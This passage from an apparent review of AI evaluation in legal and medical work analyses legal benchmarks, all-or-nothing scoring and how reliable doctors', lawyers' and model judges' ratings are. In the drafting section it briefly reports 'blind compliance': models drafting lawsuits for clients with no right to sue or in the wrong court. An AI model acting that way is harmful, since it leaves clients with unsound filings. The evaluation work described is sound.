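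Neither the source of the questions nor contamination fully explains the disagreement, because OpenEvidence also won on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used. It led by 14 points on accuracy there, but had trailed every general model by at least 14 points under HealthBench's own scoring. The two studies tested different versions of most systems, which may explain some of the difference. They also scored answers differently. HealthBench's scoring used a model judge to check whether an answer contained the items on a list, while Feng and colleagues had doctors choose the answer they thought better. MedQA scores predicted the winner under the model judge, but the system they predicted would win lost when doctors chose.

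## Legal summaries, research and drafting rated by lawyers

Work-based legal benchmarks test AI models on tasks that senior lawyers routinely give junior ones and then review, such as summarising a document, researching a point of law or drafting a contract. Practising lawyers usually write the tasks and the marking criteria, but an AI model does most of the marking, so only a few of the scores below come directly from lawyers.

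### Summaries

A lawyer who asks for a summary of a judgment needs the holding (what the court decided and why), the procedural posture (what stage the case has reached) and any date that starts a deadline. The summary must not contain anything invented, because the lawyer may repeat it to a client without rereading the judgment.

ROUGE, the measure of shared wording that BRIDGE used for medical summaries, does not directly measure any of this. Suppose the reference summary is "The court denied the motion to dismiss", which means the lawsuit continues. The summary "The court granted the motion to dismiss" means the lawsuit is over, but this summary shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 86 out of 100 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. "The judge let the lawsuit proceed" is correct but scores 31.

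Studies with lawyers have found the same weakness. In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three legal experts rated 35 summaries of Indian cases produced by seven algorithms. Algorithms that had learned from example summaries did better on ROUGE, but not in the experts' ratings. The experts also found that many summaries began well and got worse from the middle onwards, a serious fault because the outcome of a case usually comes last. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), two lawyers assessed 189 summaries of Swiss court decisions. Their ratings correlated at only 0.26 with ROUGE, and no more strongly with a model judge's marks.

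Newer methods check a summary fact by fact. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a system that uses a list of facts to help people compare and correct summaries of sworn testimony. Vals AI scored summaries against such lists in its first report on legal tools, published in February 2025. Law firms supplied documents, questions and the points a good answer had to include. Four commercial tools and a group of independent lawyers did the same tasks. The lawyers had two weeks and did not know they were part of a study.

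| Task | Required points | Lawyers | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | 197 | 50.3% | 58.9–77.2% |
| Answering questions about a document | 77 | 70.1% | 72.7–94.8% |
| Answering questions about a court transcript | 54 | 53.7% | 64.8–77.8% |
| Amending or reviewing a contract (redlining) | 69 | 79.7% | 53.6–59.4% |

All four tools beat the lawyers at summarising. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel did best, and its lead is too large to be chance. The weakest tool led by about nine points, which could be chance.

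The firms had listed about ten points for each document, and the lawyers had to guess which ones, so their scores don't prove that they write bad summaries. One task was to summarize, in one paragraph, a new money-laundering rule that ran to more than 100 pages. An answer that left out the $5,000 threshold for reporting a transaction scored 75%. Longer answers generally scored higher, though a busy partner might prefer a shorter one. Vals AI observed that the lawyers tended to write tersely in another task.

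The scoring method also counted only the required points that an answer contained. A tool that included all ten required points and invented an eleventh would normally have scored 100%, although a lawyer can't accept an invented point in a summary. The February figures are therefore good evidence that the tools of early 2025 left out less than busy lawyers did, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the rest of the summary.

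Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, tested a much shorter kind of summary, the headings in briefs to the US Supreme Court, which each state a section's argument in one sentence. A model judge, using guides to good brief-writing, gave GPT-4o's headings an average of 4.3 out of 5 and the lawyers' own headings 4.0, even though the researchers had discarded the weakest of the lawyers' headings. On 168 briefs published too recently to be in the models' training data, GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 and the lawyers' 3.5.

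The researchers had also recruited legal experts as raters, but the experts often disagreed, and some appeared to have used AI to write their justifications. A legally trained member of the team, who had helped design the test, then reviewed all the ratings and considered the AI judge's fairer. The result is therefore based on one model's ratings of another model's work.

Performance was much worse when the text given to the model did not contain the answer. When the researchers removed one heading from a brief, Llama 3.1 identified where it belonged only 18 times out of 100. The best search method put the precedent the lawyer had cited among its first five results 31.5% of the time. This slightly understates how well the search worked, because a lawyer can often choose from several cases to support the same point, and most of the failed searches the team reviewed had found a case on the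 right topic.

### Legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025, compared lawyers from a US firm with three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. All of them answered 200 questions that law firms had contributed as typical of their work. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

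The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT matched the specialist products at about 80%, but the specialist products cited better sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the products, and Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks mainly because their answers were brief.

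Some of the report's other figures are inconsistent. According to the report, the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and trailed by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. That would put the products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the actual gap was between five and nine points.

A bigger limitation is that all the market leaders were missing from the study, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. They include LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which own the databases that many American lawyers use. The result therefore shows that some AI products could match lawyers on single, self-contained questions in July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers, but not how the products that most law firms buy would have done.

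At the Australian law firm Allens (2025), 23 senior lawyers assessed seven models on 30 questions about Australian law. Three of the models beat the best score from the year before.

Vals AI's Legal Research Bench is harder. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, each of which took about four hours of lawyers' time. In one public example, a haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers that broke down. The manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulage company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance company. It can't, because under Virginia law the duty to pay in this kind of lease doesn't depend on whether the equipment works. The model can search the web and a database of cases for up to three hours. To be correct, an answer must meet every item on the rubric and have valid citations.

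For the paper on the benchmark, Vals AI tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of questions, and by 5 November the leading score had reached 55.77%. Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them conflicting. On the November ranking, models passed an average of 49% of health law questions but only 16% of family law questions.

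The researchers also gave the same 13 models the same questions without search tools, as in a closed-book exam. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every model without tools scored below the weakest model with them. The rank correlation between the two sets of results, which Vals AI doesn't report, is about 0.64. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth without tools but tenth with them. A model's knowledge of the law therefore predicts its rank as a researcher moderately well, but barely predicts how many questions it will get right once it can look things up.

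### Invented and misdescribed sources

A legal research tool may cite a case that doesn't exist, or a real case that doesn't support the point. In a 2025 Stanford study, Magesh and colleagues checked commercial tools for both kinds of error. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Vals AI's paper. The finding attracted attention because tools that search real databases were supposed to have solved the problem. The products have changed a great deal since, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

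In the more recent Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of runs produced an answer that met every item on the rubric but failed because a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because it leaves out bad citations in answers that had already failed for other reasons. About 27% of runs passed outright, so roughly one in seven of the answers that met the full rubric had a faulty citation, though some of these faults may have been only broken links.

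In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a Thomson Reuters executive argues that misdescribed sources are more dangerous than invented ones. A lawyer who looks up an invented case soon finds that it doesn't exist. But if the case is real and the legal statement is accurate, the lawyer has to read the cited passage to discover that it doesn't support the statement. Few lawyers will do this for every citation in a long memo, and some have filed documents in court without even checking that the cited cases exist, as a later section describes.

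Benchmarks have begun to penalise such errors. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis says this is because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a main factor in which documents they preferred.

### Drafting and advice

In Vals AI's February 2025 report, lawyers beat every AI tool on two tasks, one of which was redlining (marking changes to a contract). Harvey's tool scored 65.0% on redlining in the report's table but 59.4% in its text. The lower figure is probably right, because it equals 41 of the 69 required points and no whole number of points gives 65.0%. The tools handled single clauses well when these were pasted in as plain text, but they had trouble telling old wording from new in a contract with the changes already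 marked. In one example, only one clause had changed. Harvey's tool listed that change along with many that nobody had made, while the lawyers described only the new clause and its effect. Vals AI tested the products' general assistants, not their dedicated redlining features, and the results are nearly two years old.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese legal work on a larger scale. Its 850 questions come from court judgments, consultation records and cases supplied by law firms. There are 750 that require analysing a dispute, 60 that imitate a consultation and 40 that require drafting a court document. A model judge marks the answers against about 12,500 rubric items.

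In the consultation tasks, a client tells a confused story, perhaps claiming to have been "defrauded" when the law would call it something else, and omits facts that determine the outcome. The model earns points by asking about those facts, a skill that exam questions don't test. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 scored 63% on case analysis, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on consultations it scored 28% and Gemini scored 69%. The case analysis scores alone would not have predicted this gap.

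In the drafting tasks, nearly all the models did worse for plaintiffs than for defendants. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance". If a client had no right to sue, or wanted to sue in the wrong court, models often drafted the claim anyway, whereas a competent lawyer would have refused or corrected the plan.

GPT-5.2 led overall with 69.67%, but its lead may depend on an error. Its published scores for drafting plaintiffs' and defendants' documents, 58.25% and 63.42%, average 60.8%, while the paper gives its drafting average as 68.58%. Drafting makes up 30% of the overall score, although fewer than 5% of the questions are drafting tasks. If 60.8% is correct, GPT-5.2's overall score drops to about 67.3% and the older GPT-5 moves into first place.

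For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to write questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them. The benchmark has 500 legal questions, about half written from the point of view of a non-expert user. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, worth from +10 points for something essential to −10 for a dangerous mistake, so unlike the February 2025 scoring, it can penalise wrong statements as well as omissions. The best model in November 2025 earned half the available points. The best score on the 250 hardest questions was 0.37, but Akyürek and colleagues chose those questions because models did badly on them, so a low score was guaranteed.

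### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026, has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 criteria written by experts. One task described in Mercor's *Harvey LAB* has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues spread across the client's documents, and a model must meet all 57 to pass.

In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May, 7.1%, at about $51 per task. They found a different leader in each of three groups of practice areas and concluded that law firms will need several models. The evidence for this is thin because the hidden test set has only 120 tasks. A score of 7.1% is eight or nine tasks, and a lead within a group of 40 could come from one or two. The conclusion also suits the researchers' company, whose software runs on other companies'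 models.

By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon had passed 27.08% of tasks on Vals AI's version of the benchmark. Newer models probably account for much of the rise from 7.1%, but the test also changed. Harvey removed 17 criteria that nobody could have met. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also fixed faults in the software that models use to read files and submit their work.

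The original tasks give the model the right file, as a supervising lawyer normally does for a junior. In a later extension, described in *Recursa* (2026), the model must search 9,288 files from an imaginary law firm with 46 clients, work out which matters are relevant and check that the documents it finds are current. This is closer to what a lawyer does when asked whether the firm has handled a similar case before.

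### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Harvey's benchmark has 75,000 criteria for 1,200 tasks, an average of about 62 per task. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, its probability of passing a task with *n* criteria is *pⁿ*. The table compares rubrics of that average length with the shorter ones in Legal Research Bench.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Tasks passed with about 9 criteria | Tasks passed with about 62 criteria |
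|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 62% | 4% |
| 98% | 83% | 28% |
| 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

A model can therefore have a low pass rate on Harvey's tasks while making very few mistakes. Small improvements also raise the pass rate sharply. A model that cuts its missed criteria from 4% to 2% raises its pass rate from 8% to 28%, even though an individual document has improved only slightly.

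Criteria aren't really independent. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of them in November. If they were independent, it would have passed about 9% of tasks, but it passed 27%. One reason for the higher pass rate is that mistakes cluster, since a model that misreads a contract will miss every criterion that depends on reading it correctly. Another is that some tasks have shorter rubrics and are easier to pass. If the hidden tasks are as long as the public ones, the documents that failed missed about three criteria each on average.

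Errors by the judge also matter more under this rule. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that a document meets, 46% of perfect documents would fail on a task with 62 criteria. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer would fail, but no model can be expected to reach 100%.

The choice of score can also change how models rank. On Harvey's tasks, Qwen 4 Max met slightly more criteria than Muse Ember (95.7% against 95.5%) but passed fewer tasks (21% against 25%).

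Vals AI defends all-or-nothing scoring by arguing that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it reads well and its omissions are easy to overlook. Mercor's example is a report on a company that a client wants to buy, where one missed issue can change the economics of the deal. These arguments are convincing for work that nobody will check. A lawyer who planned to send a client a memo without reading it would need to know how often the model gets everything right.

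But supervising lawyers are supposed to read the memo, so what matters to them is how long it takes to find and fix the faults, which depends on the criteria the model missed. Harvey's rubrics cover a document's structure as well as its facts and conclusions. A lawyer can add a missing heading in a minute, but a missing defence may mean repeating the research, and a lawyer who hasn't done the research may not notice the omission. All-or-nothing scoring treats the two omissions alike. Partial credit has a similar fault unless the weights are well chosen, since credit for 60 minor points can outweigh one omission that loses the case.

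Each rubric in Legal Research Bench gives three points to the central legal conclusion and to any equally important item, so answers can be judged on those items alone. On average across the paper's 13 models, answers included all the three-point items on about 70% of questions and were fully correct on 27%. The 70% figure is probably more useful to a lawyer who will review the draft, provided that someone also checks for invented material, but it doesn't measure how long the review takes.

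Alexander reports a different kind of test, in which lawyers compared complete documents. They judged CoCounsel's work better than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. Each task would take a lawyer about six hours, while CoCounsel took less than eight minutes. An overall judgement like this can take into account how serious a fault is, but it has its own problems. A later section discusses *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared overall judgements with rubrics.

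### Who built the tests

Most of these benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in legal AI.

| Test | Built by | Commercial interest | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's two reports of 2025 | Vals AI, with law firms | One or more of the companies tested were its customers | A model judge in February, lawyers and law librarians in October |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | It licenses 200 of the questions | A model judge |
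| *BRIEFME* | New York University and the University of Utah | None apparent | A model judge |
| *PLAWBENCH* | Mainly Alibaba | It tests Alibaba's own Qwen models | A model judge |
| *PRBench* | Scale AI | It sells data and testing to AI developers | A model judge |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Harvey | It sells legal AI software | Two or more model judges |
| CoCounsel's test | Thomson Reuters | It sells CoCounsel | Lawyers, alongside automatic checks |

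The results don't show obvious favouritism. Alibaba's best model ranked below several competitors' models in the company's own test. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches ‘Legal Agent Bench’* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of Harvey's benchmark, but neither had a model in the top ten in November.

A more serious problem is that Vals AI let companies withdraw from its 2025 reports before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the February report after it had been written, and Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one task. Companies that expect or see a bad result have the strongest reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make commercial tools look better than they are.

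### LegalBench scores and legal research

In the section on correlations, scores on LegalBench and Harvey's tasks had a rank correlation of 0.81 across eleven models. The same comparison can be made for legal research, now with two Anthropic models that were missing from the earlier one. The research scores are from Vals AI's ranking of 5 November 2026.

| Model | LegalBench rank | Research questions passed | Research rank | *d*² |
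|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49.52% | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 55.29% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 54.81% | 2 | 1 |
| Wonder Full | 4 | 53.37% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 38.94% | 11 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 46.15% | 7 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 7 | 49.04% | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 8 | 47.12% | 6 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 | 45.19% | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Hy4 Preview | 10 | 45.19% | 8.5 | 2.25 |
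| Inkling Small | 11 | 25.48% | 13 | 4 |
| Inkling | 12 | 28.36% | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 | 40.87% | 10 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 72.5, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 72.5) / (13 × 168) ≈ 0.80. The top four models on LegalBench are also the top four at research, in a different order. As with Harvey's tasks, some exceptions would matter to a buyer. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks fifth on LegalBench but eleventh at research, where its pass rate is 10 percentage points lower than GLM 5.3's.

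It is fair to judge this correlation against how well one work-based benchmark predicts another. Thirty-five models appear under the same name in Vals AI's rankings for legal research and for Harvey's tasks, and the two rankings correlate at only 0.66. Anthropic's models account for part of the disagreement. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 ties for fourth among the 35 at research but ranks 23rd on Harvey's tasks. Mistral Large 4 Preview differs in the other direction, rising from 28th at research to a tie for seventh on Harvey's tasks.

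These figures depend heavily on which models are compared. For the eleven models in the earlier comparison, the two work-based rankings correlate at 0.91, and LegalBench correlates with research at 0.73. For those models, then, a test of legal work predicted other legal work better than LegalBench did. Across the wider group, a law firm that chose a model for its research score could still get one of the weaker models for preparing documents from a client's files.

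## How far practitioners' ratings can be trusted

The previous two sections used ratings by doctors and lawyers, or by models imitating them, as the standard for judging models. But these ratings contain errors too. Two doctors may disagree about the same note, and a lawyer may prefer a memo because it is longer. If a benchmark doesn't match the ratings, the benchmark, the ratings or both may be wrong.

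### Rubrics against pairwise choices

A lawyer can rate a document with a rubric or choose the better of two documents. To test both methods, Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as drafting an email that tells a client what it may not do before a merger closes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three levels of quality, instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including completeness, precision and judgment. It wrote 50 versions at each level so that no result would depend on a single draft.

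The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or chose the better document in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after combining all lawyers' judgements of a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
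| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations overstate the difference between the methods for a single lawyer. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method, and combining their judgements cancels out many of the errors. If 17 lawyers each independently pick the better document 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each lawyer is right 54% of the time. Pairwise choices therefore work well for a benchmark with many raters, but a firm that asks one partner to compare two drafts can expect the intended answer only about two times in three.

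The rubrics did badly mainly because they seldom distinguished better documents from worse ones. When the researchers compared two documents from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. In the remaining comparisons, the better document scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower.

Other rubrics might do better. The study's rubrics came from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, a private set of tasks from 2024, and one had only two criteria. Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark averages about 62 criteria per task, so the result may not apply to it. Harvey supplied both the tasks and the rubrics, and one of the study's nine authors works there. Another works for Snorkel AI, a data company that recruited and paid 40 of the lawyers. The result is unfavorable to Harvey, though, because its own rubrics performed poorly.

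### Length and quality

The study's main weakness is that its "correct" order is the order the researchers requested from one model. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 chose the excellent document over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. But all six qualities varied together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear.

The instructions also changed the documents' length. Excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of pairs the higher-level document was the longer one. A rater who always chose the longer document would have identified the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

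Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the lower-level document to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but they chose it only 43.7% of the time in the new ones. The researchers explain the change with a simple model, in which *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, both in percentage points:

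- original pairs: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- new pairs: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. About two thirds of the excellent documents' advantage was therefore associated with length. Lawyers comparing documents of equal length would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time. The estimate of *Q* is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

A rate of 57% is not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. A preference for length also isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and the rewritten documents may have gained useful analysis. The study therefore provides good evidence that choosing between documents is quicker than scoring them with rubrics and can separate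 documents that rubrics score alike, but much weaker evidence that it identifies better legal work. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level document 56% of the time, compared with 75% for the three least experienced. These groups are very small, but senior lawyers may have less patience with long documents.

Rubrics also show what is wrong with a document, an advantage that this test could not measure. Ismail and colleagues argue that doctors comparing whole answers would probably find them all fluent and plausible, and miss an important omission. In one of their cases, a pregnant woman had dangerously high blood pressure and severe asthma. All three models rejected the drug labetalol because of her asthma, without weighing that risk against the drug's benefits. A rubric with a criterion for this point exposes the mistake. The argument is reasonable, but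 Ismail and colleagues didn't collect pairwise choices to test it.

### Agreement among doctors

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, clinicians' ratings of notes and answers to patients agreed at only 0.43. This figure is an intraclass correlation, which compares how much the outputs differ in their ratings with how much the raters disagree about them. The version used in MedHELM is

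ICC = (*MS*outputs − *MS*error) / *MS*outputs,

where *MS*outputs reflects the spread between the outputs' average ratings, and *MS*error reflects the disagreement that remains after allowing for some raters being stricter overall. In this invented example, two doctors rate five notes out of 5:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
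| Doctor B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Here *MS*outputs is 3.25 and *MS*error is 1.75, so the ICC is 0.46, slightly higher than in MedHELM. The doctors agree that note 2 is good and note 5 is poor, but B gives the lowest rating to the note that A ranks in the middle. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* quotes a guideline that an ICC below 0.5 means poor reliability.

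MedHELM's 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' average rating. A single clinician's rating is less reliable, at about 0.43 / (2 − 0.43) = 0.27. By the same standard formula, a researcher would need to average the ratings of about 11 clinicians to reach 0.8.

Clinicians could agree even less on the actual marks, because the MedHELM researchers rescaled each clinician's ratings before measuring agreement. A doctor who gave every note one point less than a colleague would therefore count as agreeing perfectly. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish this consistency from absolute agreement. Consistency is enough for ranking models, but a hospital that accepts only notes rated 4 or higher needs its doctors to use the same standard for a 4.

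Agreement between MedHELM's three model judges and the clinicians was 0.47, which MedHELM reports as higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. The data are too limited to show this, since the margins of error run from 0.10 to 0.69 for the judges and from 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians. The judges agreed with the clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with one another on notes (0.31 against 0.46), but more on answers to patients (0.63 against 0.52).

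HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, provides a much larger sample. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 doctors on whether a model's answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors reached a little under 0.4.

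Differences between individual doctors, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of seven unusual raters barely changed the rate of disagreement. Together, the doctor and the criterion left 82% of the variation unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer test cases could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation. Doctors also disagree in working clinics, as two groups did in a Nigerian study described in a later section.

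### Agreement among lawyers

Lawyers agree much more on narrow questions than on broad ones. *LexPilot* (2026) tests whether models ask Chinese clients about missing facts, which two legal experts can check with little room for opinion. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had legal experts score 50 simulated mediations for the parties' satisfaction, their degree of consensus, and the risk of a lawsuit. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The agreement measures in these studies (Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha) equal 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and less than 0 for agreement worse than chance.

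| What the experts judged | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow points, such as whether a model asked about the missing fact | *LexPilot* | 0.91 |
| Essays covered by the grading rules | Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Risk of a lawsuit | *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | 0.61 |
| Consensus between the parties | same | 0.53 |
| Satisfaction of the parties | same | 0.34 |
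| Essays not covered by the grading rules | Akarajaradwong and colleagues | −0.34 |

The last row covers five answers to one question about company directors. The official grading rules don't specify a mark for a candidate who reaches the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Neither view is clearly wrong, since correct advice without the citation helps a client but may not persuade a judge.

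A detailed rubric can settle such questions in advance and so raise agreement among raters. But the rubric's answers may still be wrong, and if it is limited to points that everyone can check, it may leave out much of what makes legal work good.

### How researchers check model judges

Researchers usually validate a model judge by having practitioners grade a sample of the same answers, then checking whether the judge agrees with the practitioners as often as they agree with one another. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, passed this test. Its agreement with practitioners ranged from 55% to 75%, as did practitioners' agreement with one another.

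A model judge may assess one aspect of quality well and another badly. In *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests models on writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The rank correlation between their scores and the model judge's was 0.77 for the verdict but only 0.45 for the facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o gave exam answers higher marks than the official Polish examiners did. They roughly agreed on style, but GPT-4o largely overlooked the legal weaknesses the examiners had found. Agreement with practitioners also depends on which model is the judge. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers on an issue-by-issue rubric, while weaker ones did not.

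High agreement can also be misleading. Ismail and colleagues report that three model judges matched clinicians on 93% to 95% of criteria. But clinicians reconsidered any decision that at least two judges disagreed with, which probably raised the reported agreement. The judges were also the three models whose answers they were grading.

Agreement among model judges shows even less. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test based on the work of magistrates, ranked models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges respond to real differences in quality, but four judges that all favoured long answers would also agree. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the Thai essays to 26 model judges. On the disputed answers, 22 of the judges gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched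 the strict one. Developers who choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will tend to adopt the majority's view where the experts disagree.

Earlier studies cited by Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that model judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of the answers, and for length bias by comparing answers of equal length. Using judges from a different developer than the model being rated reduces the risk of self-preference. MedHELM's judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which were also among the nine models it ranked. Changing the combination of judges left most rankings much the same, which is reassuring, but the same would happen if the judges shared a bias.

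Yang and colleagues also found a case in which a judge's penalties left the excellent documents with the lowest score. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, it awarded intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for their merits. But it deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, which left the excellent documents with 7.3 points. This may be because longer documents contained more to criticise. In pairwise choices, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-level document 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. It may be a better judge of legal work than they are, or it may just be more sensitive to the length and style that another Claude model produced when told to write an excellent document.

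### How noisy ratings weaken a correlation

Random errors in ratings make a benchmark look less predictive than it is. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test × reliability of rating).

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.95 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.43, as in MedHELM, the correlation between them would be only about 0.64 (√(0.95 × 0.43)), even if the benchmark tracked the true quality of clinical work perfectly apart from random error.

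The reliability of the ratings affects how to interpret results such as the 0.55 correlation that Kim and Yoon found between MedQA scores and human ratings. The table shows how the interpretation of that correlation would change at different levels of rating reliability, assuming a reliability of 0.95 for the benchmark.

| Reliability of ratings | Correlation for a perfect benchmark | True correlation implied by 0.55 |
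|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (one clinician) | 0.51 | 1.09, which is impossible |
| 0.43 (average of two) | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 (average of about 11) | 0.87 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.55 could therefore come from an excellent predictor and unreliable ratings, or from a moderate predictor and reliable ratings. We cannot tell which from the formula, because nobody measured the reliability of the ratings that Kim and Yoon collected from different studies.

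This correction often produces impossible values like the one in the first row. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. The limit of 0.64 is also uncertain, because MedHELM's margin of error means it could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.75.

The formula's most doubtful assumption here is that the reliability figure and the correlation describe the same kind of rating. MedHELM's 0.43 is for individual texts, whereas benchmark studies usually compare models by their average rating over many texts. Averaging reduces random error, as it did for the 17 lawyers, so the limit for such comparisons could be well above 0.64. But two leading models may differ less in quality than two individual texts do, which makes their averages harder to tell apart.

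The errors must also be unrelated to each other and to true quality. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* analyses what happens when they are related. For example, if benchmark scores and ratings are both too high for long answers, their correlation may be higher than the true one. Averaging more ratings doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share.

The benchmark's reliability of 0.95 is also an assumption. *Cross-comparison of MRCGP & MRCP(UK) in a database linkage study* gives reliabilities of about 0.75 to 0.91 for British exams for doctors. A benchmark with thousands of questions could reach 0.95 across a wide range of models, but its reliability would be close to zero for the nine models that nearly tied on MedQA. The formula applies to Pearson's *r*, while Kim and Yoon's 0.55 is an average of rank correlations, each based on only a few models,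 so the table is a rough guide.

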